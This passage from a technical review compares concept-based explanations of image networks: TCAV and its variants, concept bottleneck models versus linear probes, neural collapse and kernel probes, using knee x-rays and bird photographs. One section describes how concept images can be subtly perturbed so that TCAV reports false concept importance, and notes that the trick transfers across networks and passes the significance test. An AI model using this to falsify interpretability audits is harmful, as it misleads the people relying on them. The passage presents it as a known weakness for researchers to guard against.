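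*α-TCAV* proposes using all the data for one CAV and replacing the yes-or-no count with Φ(S/τ). An image with a derivative of zero then contributes 0.5, and one with a derivative two standard errors above zero contributes 0.98. A gentler version of the formula reproduces the average of the batch method with no more variance, at least if the errors are normal. In tests on ten attributes and ten species from the CUB bird photographs, the gentler version had the lowest variance of the four methods and the original count had the highest. The concepts' order of importance hardly changed.

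Both papers advise against relying on a single run of the original count. Averaging over batches is a sensible precaution when using that count, but smoothing makes averaging unnecessary.

### What else a CAV may contain

The bird experiment also exposed a problem that smoothing can't solve. An attribute such as a red wing is more common in some species than in others, so a CAV fitted to all the photographs with and without it partly separates species. *α-TCAV* also calculates a second direction by comparing photographs with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the differences. The two directions sometimes gave quite different TCAV scores. The comparison within species requires instance-level labels, so it can't be done with the class-level labels that Koh and colleagues used.

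Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this problem entanglement. They studied it with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, controlling which properties occurred together. One class was "striped triangles", so only stripes and triangles should matter for predicting it. When colours and shapes were independent, only those two concepts had high TCAV scores in several layers. When triangles were the only shapes that could be red, "red" had a high score too.

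Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. I don't find this conclusive. Red implied a triangle in that dataset, so the network could have used red as extra evidence without making any mistakes. But the CAVs for red and triangle had also become more similar, which alone would raise the score for red. This ambiguity is a serious limitation for the radiologist because bone spurs and joint space narrowing tend to get worse together, so a high score for "bone spur" could be partly or wholly due to narrowing.

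Two simple checks can help detect entanglement. Nicolson and colleagues compare the angles between the CAVs of different concepts to see whether unrelated concepts point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues sort images by how closely their activations align with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the CAV had encoded business suits.

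#### Layers that disagree

A concept's TCAV scores can contradict each other from layer to layer. In one of the networks that Nicolson and colleagues trained on artificial shapes, "cross" appeared to count in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next. Probes detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer, so a failure to detect the concept doesn't explain the contradiction.

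To measure how common this was, they calculated |2p − 1| for each concept and class, where p is the share of layers with a TCAV score above the average for random CAVs. The result is 1 if all the layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 for the artificial images and 0.868 for a network trained on ImageNet, so most layers agreed. But 23% of the results for the artificial images and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, so in those cases at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

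The disagreement between layers would probably remain even with better CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues proved that a step along a CAV in one layer can have the same effect as a step along a CAV in a later layer, for every input, only if the function between the layers is a linear function plus a periodic function whose period is the earlier layer's CAV. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that CAVs in different layers capture different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several layers.

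*GCAV* (2025) combines the CAVs from different layers into a single global one. The TCAV scores then varied less between layers in all the networks tested, while their averages stayed much the same. More consistent scores are easier to report, but they aren't necessarily correct.

#### Position and the choice of contrast

CAVs can also depend on where a concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues fitted one CAV to images with stripes on the left and another to images with stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand CAV had a high TCAV score, and the right-hand one often did no better than random CAVs. Location dependence can be useful if the researcher intends it. For example, a radiologist who records spurs separately for the inner and outer sides of the knee would want CAVs that distinguish them. It's a problem when the concept images happen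 to show the concept in one place and nobody notices.

A case study of skin cancer shows that scores can look reasonable despite several of these problems. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and fitted CAVs for the signs that dermatologists look for. The CAVs classified held-out images with only 50–65% accuracy when the contrast images were random, and 60–75% when they were images that lacked the sign. The TCAV scores looked convincing in both cases, because many were consistent across layers and irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

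But when they compared the CAVs that used images without the sign, the one for regular blood vessels was most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels. They suspected this happened because both used the same contrast images. They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could support meaningful TCAV scores, despite the plausible results.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) also found, more generally, that different collections of concept images produced very different explanations of the same network. The concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, and the researchers recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn.

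### Tampering with the result

Someone could exploit this sensitivity to the choice of images. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, changed TCAV results by altering the concept images while leaving the network and the photographs of the class unchanged. To make stripes look unimportant for zebras, they averaged the activations of 1,000 unrelated images, then adjusted each striped image until its activations were as close as possible to that average. They changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the images still looked striped to a person, but a CAV fitted to them no longer pointed towards stripes.

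The same method can make an irrelevant concept look important. Brown and Kvinge moved the activations of corgi photographs towards those of honeycomb textures, and corgis then appeared to matter for recognising honeycombs. They measured importance by the average size of the derivative, so taking size into account does not prevent the attack. The attacker doesn't need access to the network being tested, because striped images altered using one network also made stripes look unimportant in two networks with different architectures.

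Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on the images without the concept, which researchers choose rather arbitrarily. As a worst case, Schnoor and colleagues searched directly for a direction that would raise or lower the derivatives for chosen classes, and managed to shift them on a small image classifier.

Kim and colleagues' significance test offers little protection against altered concept images. It varies the random images from run to run but uses the same concept images every time, so a manipulated result can be highly repeatable. Brown and Kvinge repeated their analysis with 70 different sets of random images, and the effect of the attack persisted. Fitting a second CAV to concept images from an independent source would be a better check and would also help reveal accidental problems with the original images.

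## Probes and bottlenecks measured on the same data

A CAV is only useful if its linear probe can detect the concept. Koh and colleagues call high concept accuracy a necessary condition for explaining an already trained network in terms of concepts. They tested whether linear probes met this condition on the knee x-rays and bird photographs, and compared the probes with bottleneck models trained on the same concepts.

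### Training a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues made both their bottlenecks by resizing one layer of an existing network. Their knee model uses a single layer of weighted sums to turn the features of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, into ten concept estimates. A small network with two hidden layers of 50 units then computes the grade. The bird model starts with Inception-v3, a larger image network, and has 112 concept units. Another layer of weighted sums turns these into scores for the 200 species.

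Suppose that training image i has pixels xᵢ, concept labels cᵢ (with cᵢⱼ for the j-th concept) and task label yᵢ. If L_C is the loss for one concept and L_Y is the loss for the task, the independent, sequential and joint schemes work as follows:

1. The independent scheme finds g by minimising Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and finds f by minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).
2. The sequential scheme finds g in the same way and freezes it. It then finds f by minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).
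3. The joint scheme finds f and g together by minimising Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

The schemes differ in how they handle errors in the concept estimates. Suppose g estimates joint space narrowing well but sclerosis badly. In the independent scheme, f gives sclerosis as much weight as the radiologists' labels justify, and then receives poor estimates of it for new images. In the sequential scheme, f can learn to rely more on narrowing. The joint scheme can also change g so that the unit for sclerosis becomes more useful for predicting the grade, even if it matches the sclerosis labels less closely.

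λ controls how far this can go. As λ grows, the concept labels determine g almost completely, and training approaches the sequential scheme. Koh and colleagues tried several values and chose the one with the highest task accuracy among models that still had high concept accuracy on validation images. This gave λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds. These values are less different than they look because the formula adds up the concept losses, so the 112 losses for the birds, weighted at 0.01 each, have a total weight of 1.12.

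Training on the task can reduce concept accuracy, but it doesn't always. Koh and colleagues found that the joint scheme had a slightly higher concept error than the sequential scheme on the knee data and a slightly lower one on the bird data. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that adding the task loss reduced concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6% in a bird model that computes each concept score from one small patch of the photograph.

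Reading a concept from a trained bottleneck requires no further fitting. For the knee data, each unit's value is the concept estimate, in standard deviations from the training average. For the bird data, each unit holds a score that the sigmoid σ converts into a probability, as in logistic regression.

### How much less accurate the probes were

Koh and colleagues then fitted a linear probe for each concept to standard models trained on the same images. The table shows test error as RMSE for the knees and as the fraction of wrong answers for the birds.

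| Model | Concept error, knees | Concept error, birds | Task error, knees | Task error, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.529 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.527 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.543 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard model (concepts read by linear probe) | 0.680 | 0.093 | 0.441 | 0.175 |

The probes were clearly worse on both datasets. On the knee dataset, the best probe had an error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottlenecks. Repeating the training from different random starts changed the probe's error by about 0.04 at most (two standard deviations), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.15.

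The knee errors are easier to interpret as shares of variance. Because the concepts have a standard deviation of 1 on the training set, the squared RMSE is roughly the share of variance that the estimates leave unexplained. The probe left about 46% of the variance in the radiologists' labels unexplained (0.68² ≈ 0.46), and the bottlenecks left about 28% (0.53² ≈ 0.28). The correlations between estimates and labels averaged 0.72 for the probe and 0.84 for the bottlenecks, which corresponds to similar unexplained shares of 48% and 29%.

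Even a perfect reader of x-rays might not get this to zero, because the label for every concept except joint space narrowing came from a single radiologist, whose judgement another might not share. The Osteoarthritis Initiative assessed those concepts only in people who had a grade of at least 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in setting them to zero for everyone else. A network that can recognise a healthy knee will therefore get many concept labels right without examining spurs or sclerosis separately. This makes it hard to know how much of the probe's 54% reflects individual findings rather than overall severity. Predicting each concept from the true grade alone would have been a useful baseline, but they don't report one.

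On the birds, the probe's error of 0.093 amounts to about ten wrong attributes per photograph out of 112, compared with three or four for the bottlenecks. That is hardly better than the 10% error of always answering "absent", but the F1 score shows that this comparison is too harsh. For one attribute it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the correct "present" answers, FP the false ones and FN the attributes that the probe missed. Always answering "absent" gives an F1 of 0. The probe averaged 0.77 and the bottleneck 0.92. In fact, if every attribute were present in exactly 10% of the photographs, an error of 0.093 would limit F1 to 0.68. Some attributes must therefore be more common than that, or the probe's errors must fall very unevenly across them, and the 10% baseline is only a rough guide.

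Koh and colleagues also probed a self-explaining neural network. This kind of network learns a small set of features without concept labels, under constraints meant to make the features interpretable. They gave it ten features, to match the ten knee concepts, and fitted linear probes to those features. The concept error was again 0.68. The design may have made the features easier to interpret in other ways, but it didn't bring them closer to the radiologists' concepts. Koh and colleagues could not run this test on the bird data because the software needed too much memory.

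### What the bottleneck costs

On the knee data, the bottlenecks did at least as well as the standard model, with errors of 0.418 to 0.435, compared with 0.441. Koh and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as comparable on both datasets, but this overstates how well the bottlenecks did on the bird data. The joint bottleneck misidentified 19.9% of birds and the standard model 17.5%. The independent and sequential bottlenecks misidentified about 24%, nearly 40% more than the standard model.

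A standard bird model without the narrow layer had an error of 17.3%, so passing the features through a small layer did almost no harm by itself. A multitask model, which predicts the concepts and the species from shared features, had the lowest error at 16.2%, so learning about concepts seems to help with naming birds. The bottleneck models lose accuracy because they have to predict the species from the 112 concept estimates alone.

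Koh and colleagues analysed when a bottleneck should help in a simplified setting where every relationship is linear. The input has d numbers, there are k concepts, and the task label depends on the input only through the concepts. The excess error is the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. With unlimited data, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's excess error to that of a direct regression is at most

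((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_C² is the variance of the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² is the variance of the additional noise in the task label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and σ_Y² four times σ_C², the bound is (0.04 + 1) / 5, or about 0.21. The bottleneck does well when the concepts are few and less noisy than the task label. The knee task resembles this setting because radiologists use the concepts to assign the grade. A bird's species also shows in features outside the list of attributes, which the analysis doesn't allow for.

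A bottleneck can also be more accurate than a standard model when conditions change. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and a different kind during testing. The standard model then misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottlenecks 48–50%. Attributes such as wing colour occur in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting them. The bottlenecks' concept errors still doubled to about 7%. The experiment has no corresponding figure for a probe, so it doesn't show whether the gap in concept accuracy widens when the backgrounds change.

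More recent results suggest that how much accuracy a bottleneck loses depends on the method. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), a class probe, which uses no concepts, classified 84.4% of the birds correctly, while four bottleneck methods ranged from 73.4% to 82.0%. On celebrity faces, the best of those four reached 42.4%, compared with 39.1% for the class probe. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports no loss of accuracy on the birds for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with several numbers instead of one. It reached 81.8%, compared with 81.7% for a network without concepts. However, the label predictor in such a model receives more than the concept scores that a person would read.

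### What else differed between the two methods

The knee comparison is fairly clean because the bottleneck and the best linear probe differed mainly in the features they used. Both estimated the ten concepts as weighted sums of ResNet-18 features, taken at about the same stage of the network. Koh and colleagues fitted probes after every block of the standard model's ResNet and at the model's later layers, and the best one used the output of the final ResNet block. Training adjusted the ResNet's last 12 convolutional layers to predict the concepts in the bottlenecks, but only to predict the grade in the standard model, whose features the probe used.

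So the experiment measures how much concept accuracy improves when the features can adapt to the concept labels. It doesn't show that bottleneck units predict concepts better than probes in general, but it is still the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to collect concept labels before training, as Koh and colleagues point out. They don't report whether they regularised the probes or how many labels they trained them on, both of which affect the score. They also give no results for probes on the ImageNet network before it was trained on knees, which would show whether learning to grade arthritis had made the concepts easier or harder for a probe to predict.

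The bird comparison is weaker because the probe read only one layer, the fully connected layer before the species scores. The paper doesn't give this layer's width, but it was very probably 112, because the standard model has the same layers as the bottleneck model, and Koh and colleagues treat the version without the narrow layer as a separate model. An ordinary Inception-v3 has 2,048 features just before this layer. Narrowing them to 112 had little effect on species accuracy, but it could easily have discarded information about wings and beaks that wasn't needed to predict the species.

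#### A bird probe without the narrow layer

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) provide a partial check in *Now You See Me (CME)*. They probed an Inception-v3 without the narrow layer, trained on the same birds with the same 112 class-level attributes. It classified 82.7% of the birds correctly, and its 17.3% error matches that of Koh and colleagues' corresponding model. They compared it with the saved sequential bottleneck from Koh and colleagues' study.

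Their first method fitted logistic regressions to the output of the final convolutional block, averaged over all positions in the image. The second fitted a logistic regression at each of several layers and kept the best layer for each concept. The average F1 scores were:

| Method | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on the final block | 85.9 |
| Best layer for each concept | 86.3 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 92.0 |

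The bottleneck's score is the same as in the original comparison, but the gap has shrunk from 15 points to about 6. The smaller gap is good evidence that the choice of layer caused much of the original gap on the birds, although differences in how the two groups fitted their probes could have contributed. The probes had concept labels for only 15 photographs per species, about half of the training set, so more labels might have narrowed the gap further. Choosing a separate layer for each concept added almost nothing. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that the final block of such a deep network already contains the high-level features that the attributes require.

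The remaining gap still affected species classification. When Kazhdan and colleagues trained a new classifier to name the species from the concept estimates, it was right 69.8% of the time with the first method and 70.8% with the second, compared with 75.7% for the bottleneck. The errors were also concentrated in some photographs. With the second method, a quarter of the test photographs had at least four wrong attributes.

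Kazhdan and colleagues treat the bottleneck as an upper bound on the concept information that a model can learn from the data. On this view, the gap between the probe's score and the bottleneck's shows how much learnable information is either missing from the standard network or present in a form the probe can't read. The interpretation was clearer for artificial images of simple shapes, because they knew which concepts each network needed. One network had learned to identify shape, and another the combination of shape and size. Using 100 labelled images, their method predicted the needed concepts accurately and the others poorly, so a low score correctly described the network.

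But a trained bottleneck is a benchmark rather than an upper bound. The joint bird model of Koh and colleagues had a lower concept error than the sequential model used as the bound here, and a better network or training method could reduce the error further. The score also depends heavily on which labels count as correct. When Saralajew and colleagues trained joint bottlenecks on the birds, concept accuracy was 94.8% with class-level labels but only 80.2% with the original instance-level labels, which contain many mistakes. All the bird results above use class-level labels, so they can't settle which method is better at detecting the concepts visible in a particular photograph.

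### Training on concepts without a bottleneck

The multitask model would have been a good control for the original comparison, because it learns from concept labels without a bottleneck. If it predicted the concepts as well as a bottleneck model did, the bottleneck model's advantage would come from the labels rather than the structure. Koh and colleagues report the multitask model's task error but not its concept error.

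Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, tested something in between, by probing for concepts that a model had not learned in networks that had learned others. They trained two models on the birds with labels for 28 randomly chosen attributes, then fitted logistic regressions to predict the other 84. One was a hybrid bottleneck, which adds unlabelled units to the concept units. The other was a concept embedding model. For each concept, this model computes one vector **c**⁺ for "present" and another **c**⁻ for "absent", and mixes them according to the estimated probability p:

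**c** = p**c**⁺ + (1 − p)**c**⁻.

The vectors had 16 entries each, so both models gave the probe 448 numbers. The probes predicted the 84 attributes with 91.8% accuracy from the hybrid bottleneck and 94.3% from the concept embedding model.

The experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues shows that two models trained with the same concept labels can differ by 2.5 points on concepts outside those labels, so how a model represents its concepts matters as well as whether it learned from concept labels. The experiment does not show whether learning some concepts makes others easier to read, because they give no probe result for a network trained without concepts. Their figures also cannot be compared directly with the 90.7% accuracy of the probe on a standard model or the roughly 97% of the bottlenecks, because those came from different networks and sets of attributes.

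*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to supplying the missing control. It compares a linear probe on a standard model, a joint bottleneck, and a standard model fine-tuned on the concepts and the task together. It measures concept accuracy with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that an input with the concept scores higher than one without it. Random scores would give 0.5. For rare concepts, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is often more informative, because it depends on how many of the highest-scoring inputs have the concept.

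| Data | Measure | Probe on standard model | Multitask model | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | AUROC | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| Animal photographs | AUROC | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Chest x-rays | AUROC | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.744 |
| Chest x-rays | AUPR | 0.170 | 0.187 | 0.224 |

On the artificial data, the bottleneck performed much better than the probe, and multitask training closed a little over half of the gap. This suggests that much of the bottleneck's advantage comes from training the features on concept labels. The rest may come from having more of these labels rather than from the bottleneck's structure, because the bottleneck had them for the whole training set, while the multitask model had them only for a smaller validation set.

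The probes and bottlenecks hardly differed on the animal photographs. The dataset is large, its 85 attributes have class-level labels, and all the models recognised the species easily. Those are most of the conditions a probe needs to work well.

The chest x-rays are closer to the radiologist's problem. The concepts were findings taken from radiologists' reports, and the task was to decide whether the x-ray showed any finding at all. The probe and the bottleneck had equal AUROC, but the bottleneck had a clearly higher AUPR, so it was better at ranking the x-rays that were most likely to show a finding. Its probabilities were less accurate. Laguna and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which was 0.046 for the probe and 0.053 for the bottleneck (lower is better).

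## Why a probe recovers less than a bottleneck

A linear probe can recover less than a bottleneck for several reasons, each with a different remedy. If a standard model has discarded the information about bone spurs, no probe can recover it, and only changing the network will help. If the information is still there but no weighted sum can extract it, a more flexible probe may be enough. The probe may also have been trained on too few concept labels, or on data in which two concepts nearly always occur together. The knee comparison measured the combined effect of these problems, with an error of 0.68 for the probe and about 0.53 for the bottlenecks.

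### Information that the task does not require

Suppose that each input contains two independent quantities, a and b, with the same distribution, mean 0 and variance 1, and that the task label is a + b. A network can predict this label perfectly while passing on only the sum s. The best estimate of a from s is then s/2, because a and b contribute equally to the sum on average. The error of this estimate is

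a − s/2 = (a − b)/2,

which has a variance of (1 + 1)/4 = ½ and so an RMSE of √½ ≈ 0.71. Always guessing the average would give 1. More concept labels or a cleverer probe can't improve on 0.71, because all inputs with the same sum have the same activations. A bottleneck with labels for a and b can do better, because the input contains both.

With ten independent quantities instead of two, the sum is a much worse predictor of each one, and the error rises to √0.9 ≈ 0.95. Correlation between the quantities lowers the error. If every pair has correlation r, the best linear estimate from the sum leaves 0.9 × (1 − r) of the variance unexplained. For r = 0.49, that is 46%, the same as the probe's result on the knees. If the ten findings are about that strongly correlated, a network that computed only overall severity could therefore have produced the probe's score.

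The general rule behind the example is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so

I(concept; layer 2) ≤ I(concept; layer 1) ≤ I(concept; input),

where I is mutual information. Once a layer has lost something about a concept, no later layer or probe can restore it. But the theorem also allows every layer to pass on everything, so only measurements can show whether training on a task causes a loss.

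In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) took such measurements on artificial images in which shape, colour and texture varied independently. They trained networks to classify one of the three properties, then fitted linear probes for all three and compared the results with those from untrained networks. Training raised probe accuracy for the classified property, unless it was already perfect, and lowered it for the other two, though it stayed above chance. In AlexNet, an older image network, accuracy for the other two properties fell from the last convolutional layer onwards. It also fell there in the untrained network, so training was not the only cause.

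Training can make a concept harder to read from a network even when the concept predicts the label. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour remained almost perfectly readable, but at some layers shape was harder to read than in an untrained network. Training favoured whichever property had been easier to read beforehand. Something similar may happen with knee X-rays, where spurs and joint space narrowing both predict the grade and a network could rely mostly on one of them. This is a conjecture, because Koh and colleagues report only their probe's average over the ten concepts.

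These probes were linear, so a property could have become harder for them to read without being lost. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) gives some evidence that doesn't depend on a linear probe, by reporting the mutual information between single units and image features irrelevant to the network's task. This information rose through the early layers and fell in the deeper ones. The rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to whole layers. Even where the information fell, several units together could still hold what no single unit does.

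#### Neural collapse

Classification networks also tend to lose variety within each class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, continued to train networks that already classified all their training examples correctly. They tracked

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C,

where Σ_W is the covariance of the last-layer activations within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, † marks a pseudo-inverse, Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and C is the number of classes. The value fell as training went on, which means that the examples of each class were shrinking towards a single point compared with the distances between classes. If this neural collapse were complete, all photographs of zebras would have the same last-layer activations, and a probe there could recover only what all zebras have in common.

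The contraction starts well before the last layer. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proved that in certain networks each layer reduces the spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, by at least a roughly constant factor. If each layer halved it, five layers would leave 1/32. The proof covers networks whose layers only compute weighted sums, and it assumes nearly orthogonal training inputs and weights that are small, balanced between layers and close to low rank. The contraction is well established, but measurements of its rate differ. Wang and colleagues measured a pattern in ordinary networks similar to the one they proved, whereas *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) found that the spread fell in a straight line through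 the shallower layers and then levelled off.

A probe can still recover a difference that has contracted, because it can multiply a small difference by a large weight. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) also notes that the activations of real networks usually stop short of exact collapse. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested how much of the difference between classes survives when they share a label. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane or dog", and trained a network on the five merged labels. The last-layer activations collapsed into five groups, as expected, but each group contained two separate clusters, one for each original class. An algorithm found these clusters without the original labels. A linear classifier fitted to them then identified the ten original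 classes in test images with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten.

The clusters persisted after 1,000 passes through the training data, but they depended on how different the merged classes were. With 20 natural groups of classes, such as aquatic mammals, the network separated bicycles from buses but not from motorcycles, and it mixed up crabs and lobsters. The clusters did not appear in VGG, one of the three network designs that Yang and colleagues tried. Two knees with the same grade and slightly different spurs probably differ more like a crab and a lobster than like an airplane and a dog.

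Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Yang and colleagues proved that a small network trained on data made of four well-separated clusters keeps clusters apart even when they share a label. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) proves nearly the opposite for another idealised network, which can hardly detect the features of subclasses after training on coarse labels. If a class has k equally common subclasses, the features specific to one subclass occur about 1/k as often as the features shared by the whole class, so the network's response to the shared features grows much faster. Neither proof describes a real image network closely enough to predict what a probe will find in it.

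Neural collapse applies even less directly to the knee models, because it concerns classes and they predicted the grade as a single number. There is good direct evidence, though, that training on a task can make features match concepts less closely. When Saralajew and colleagues added the task loss to the bird bottleneck, its concept accuracy fell by about 20 points and a class probe on its concept scores improved from 43% to 55%.

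#### Why the birds are different

Lost information explains very little of the gap between the probe and the bottleneck on the bird data. All birds of a species share the same attribute labels, so a network that classifies the species correctly has all the information those labels contain. One could look up the attributes in a table using the species the standard model predicts.

Such a table would have been more accurate than the linear probe. Suppose each attribute is present in 10% of species, and a wrong answer is no closer to the true species than one chosen at random. When the model is wrong, the predicted and true species would then differ in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of their attributes. Since the standard model misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the table's overall error would be 0.175 × 0.18 ≈ 0.03. That is about the same as the bottlenecks' error and a third of the probe's 0.093. If attributes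 were twice as common, the error would still be only 0.056. The calculation is rough, but species mistaken for each other usually look alike, which would make the true figure lower. The network computes its species scores from the layer the probe read, so the probe must have missed information in that layer.

### Concepts that no flat boundary can separate

A layer can contain all the information needed to identify a concept even when no linear probe can recover the concept perfectly. Suppose that a concept is present when the activations of two units, z₁ and z₂, have the same sign. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the concept, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) don't. For a linear score w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b, the scores of the first two points add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the other two. A perfect probe would need a positive total for the first pair and a negative total for the second, which is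 impossible. Logistic regression fitted to the four points gives each a probability of 0.5, and the difference between the means of the two classes is zero.

A nonlinear probe with four hidden units solves the problem. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, which is enough to build the score

|z₁ + z₂| − |z₁ − z₂|.

This gives 3 − 1 = 2 for (2, 1) and 1 − 3 = −2 for (2, −1). The score is positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ. The network's next layers could compute the same score, so a concept that no linear probe can recover may still affect the prediction.

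*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains why a linear probe could miss a concept that an ordinary classifier represents. The last step of most classifiers is linear, so training pushes the network to make the classes linearly separable, but doesn't push it to do the same for concepts. With the classes tiger, zebra, lion and cow, the activations could form four clusters at the corners of a square, with the two striped animals at opposite corners. A linear boundary can then separate any one animal from the rest, but not the striped animals from the plain ones.

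Whether this occurs depends on how many dimensions the clusters occupy. In three dimensions, the four clusters can form a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can then separate any group of them from the rest. For 200 species, 199 dimensions are enough to guarantee this, provided the class averages are spread over all of them. Neural collapse would help, because it moves the class averages towards such an arrangement.

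The bird layer that Koh and colleagues probed was very probably only 112 units wide, which is too narrow for the guarantee. By Cover's theorem, a flat boundary could still make about 97% of all possible divisions of 200 points in general position. But the photographs of each species form a cloud rather than a single point, and tightly packed clouds may overlap at the boundary.

Some evidence suggests that width matters in practice. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), researchers trained networks on three coarse classes of photographs, then refitted the last layer to distinguish the finer classes within them. Widening the last hidden layer made essentially no difference to accuracy on the coarse classes but raised it on the finer ones. This agrees with the bird results of Kazhdan and colleagues, whose probes read a network without the narrow layer and came much closer to the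 bottleneck.

#### Probes with curved boundaries

To detect concepts that form several clusters, Crabbé and van der Schaar compare an input with the labelled examples near it. For activations **a**, they define the density

ρ(**a**) = (mean of κ(**a**, **a**ᵢ) over examples with the concept) − (mean of κ(**a**, **a**ⱼ) over examples without it),

where the kernel κ is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. The concept activation region is roughly where ρ is positive, and it can consist of separate pieces. In practice, they find its boundary with a support vector machine that uses the same kernel, which avoids comparing each input with every example.

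"Concept Activation Regions" compared kernel probes with linear probes on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and the CUB birds, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. The kernel probes were substantially more accurate on held-out data, and their advantage was largest in the deeper layers. The paper also calculated the share of each class's inputs that fell inside the region the kernel probe assigned to a concept. For the birds, this share had a correlation of 0.86 with the true share of the class that showed the concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores. This comparison is a little unfair to TCAV, which isn't meant to measure how often a concept is present.

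The advantage in accuracy could arise because the network represents white breasts nonlinearly, or because the kernel probe identifies the cluster for each species and memorises which species have white breasts, much like the lookup table above. The second explanation is possible because Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts with an unambiguous link to the classes. A control with a made-up attribute, assigned to species at random, would help to distinguish the two.

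In language models, nonlinear probes have often performed barely better than linear ones, as with Hewitt and Liang's probes for parts of speech. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares linear probes with two-layer nonlinear ones for detecting misconceptions in frozen language models. The nonlinear probe's F1, averaged over the classes, was lower in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.024, and was never more than 0.012 higher. A two-layer probe can imitate a linear one closely, so its lower scores must come from the difficulty of fitting it, which could also hide a small nonlinear component.

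*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) states the usual rule that a significant gap between linear and nonlinear probes indicates a nonlinear representation. The rule holds only if the nonlinear probe also passes a control with random labels.

A low linear score can also mislead for simpler reasons. One of Kazhdan and colleagues' networks classified artificial images by shape with 100% accuracy. They fitted logistic regressions to the averaged output of its last convolutional layer, but a label predictor built on those concept estimates was only 24.5% accurate, even though the label was the shape itself. Their own method was 100% accurate. It could also choose later layers, and it classified each image by its neighbours in activation space, so either difference could explain the improvement.

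### Too few labels for the size of the layer

A probe has one weight for every unit, and it has to estimate all of them from the labelled examples. For a graded concept, one can calculate the cost exactly in a simple case. If the activations are normally distributed and the researcher uses least squares without a penalty, the expected squared error on new data is

σ² × (1 + d / (n − d − 1)),

where d is the number of units, n is the number of labelled examples (more than d + 1), and σ² is the error of the best possible linear probe, assumed to be the same for every input. With 512 units and 600 examples, the expected error is almost seven times σ². With 21,340 examples, the number in the knee training set, it is only 2.5% above σ².

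So a shortage of labels could explain almost none of the knee gap or a large part of it, depending on how Koh and colleagues fed the network's output to the probe, which they don't report. The final block of their ResNet-18 computes 512 features at each of 16 × 16 positions. If they averaged each feature over the positions and used all the training labels, the probe had 512 weights per concept and plenty of data. If they flattened the output, as Kim and colleagues did for CAVs, the probe had 131,072 weights per concept, about six times the number of training x-rays. In that case, the formula no longer applies and the result depends heavily on regularisation.

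Kazhdan and colleagues fitted 2,048 weights per concept with only 3,000 labelled bird photographs, so a shortage of labels may explain part of the gap that remained on the birds. But the formula is only a rough guide to logistic regression on yes-or-no concepts.

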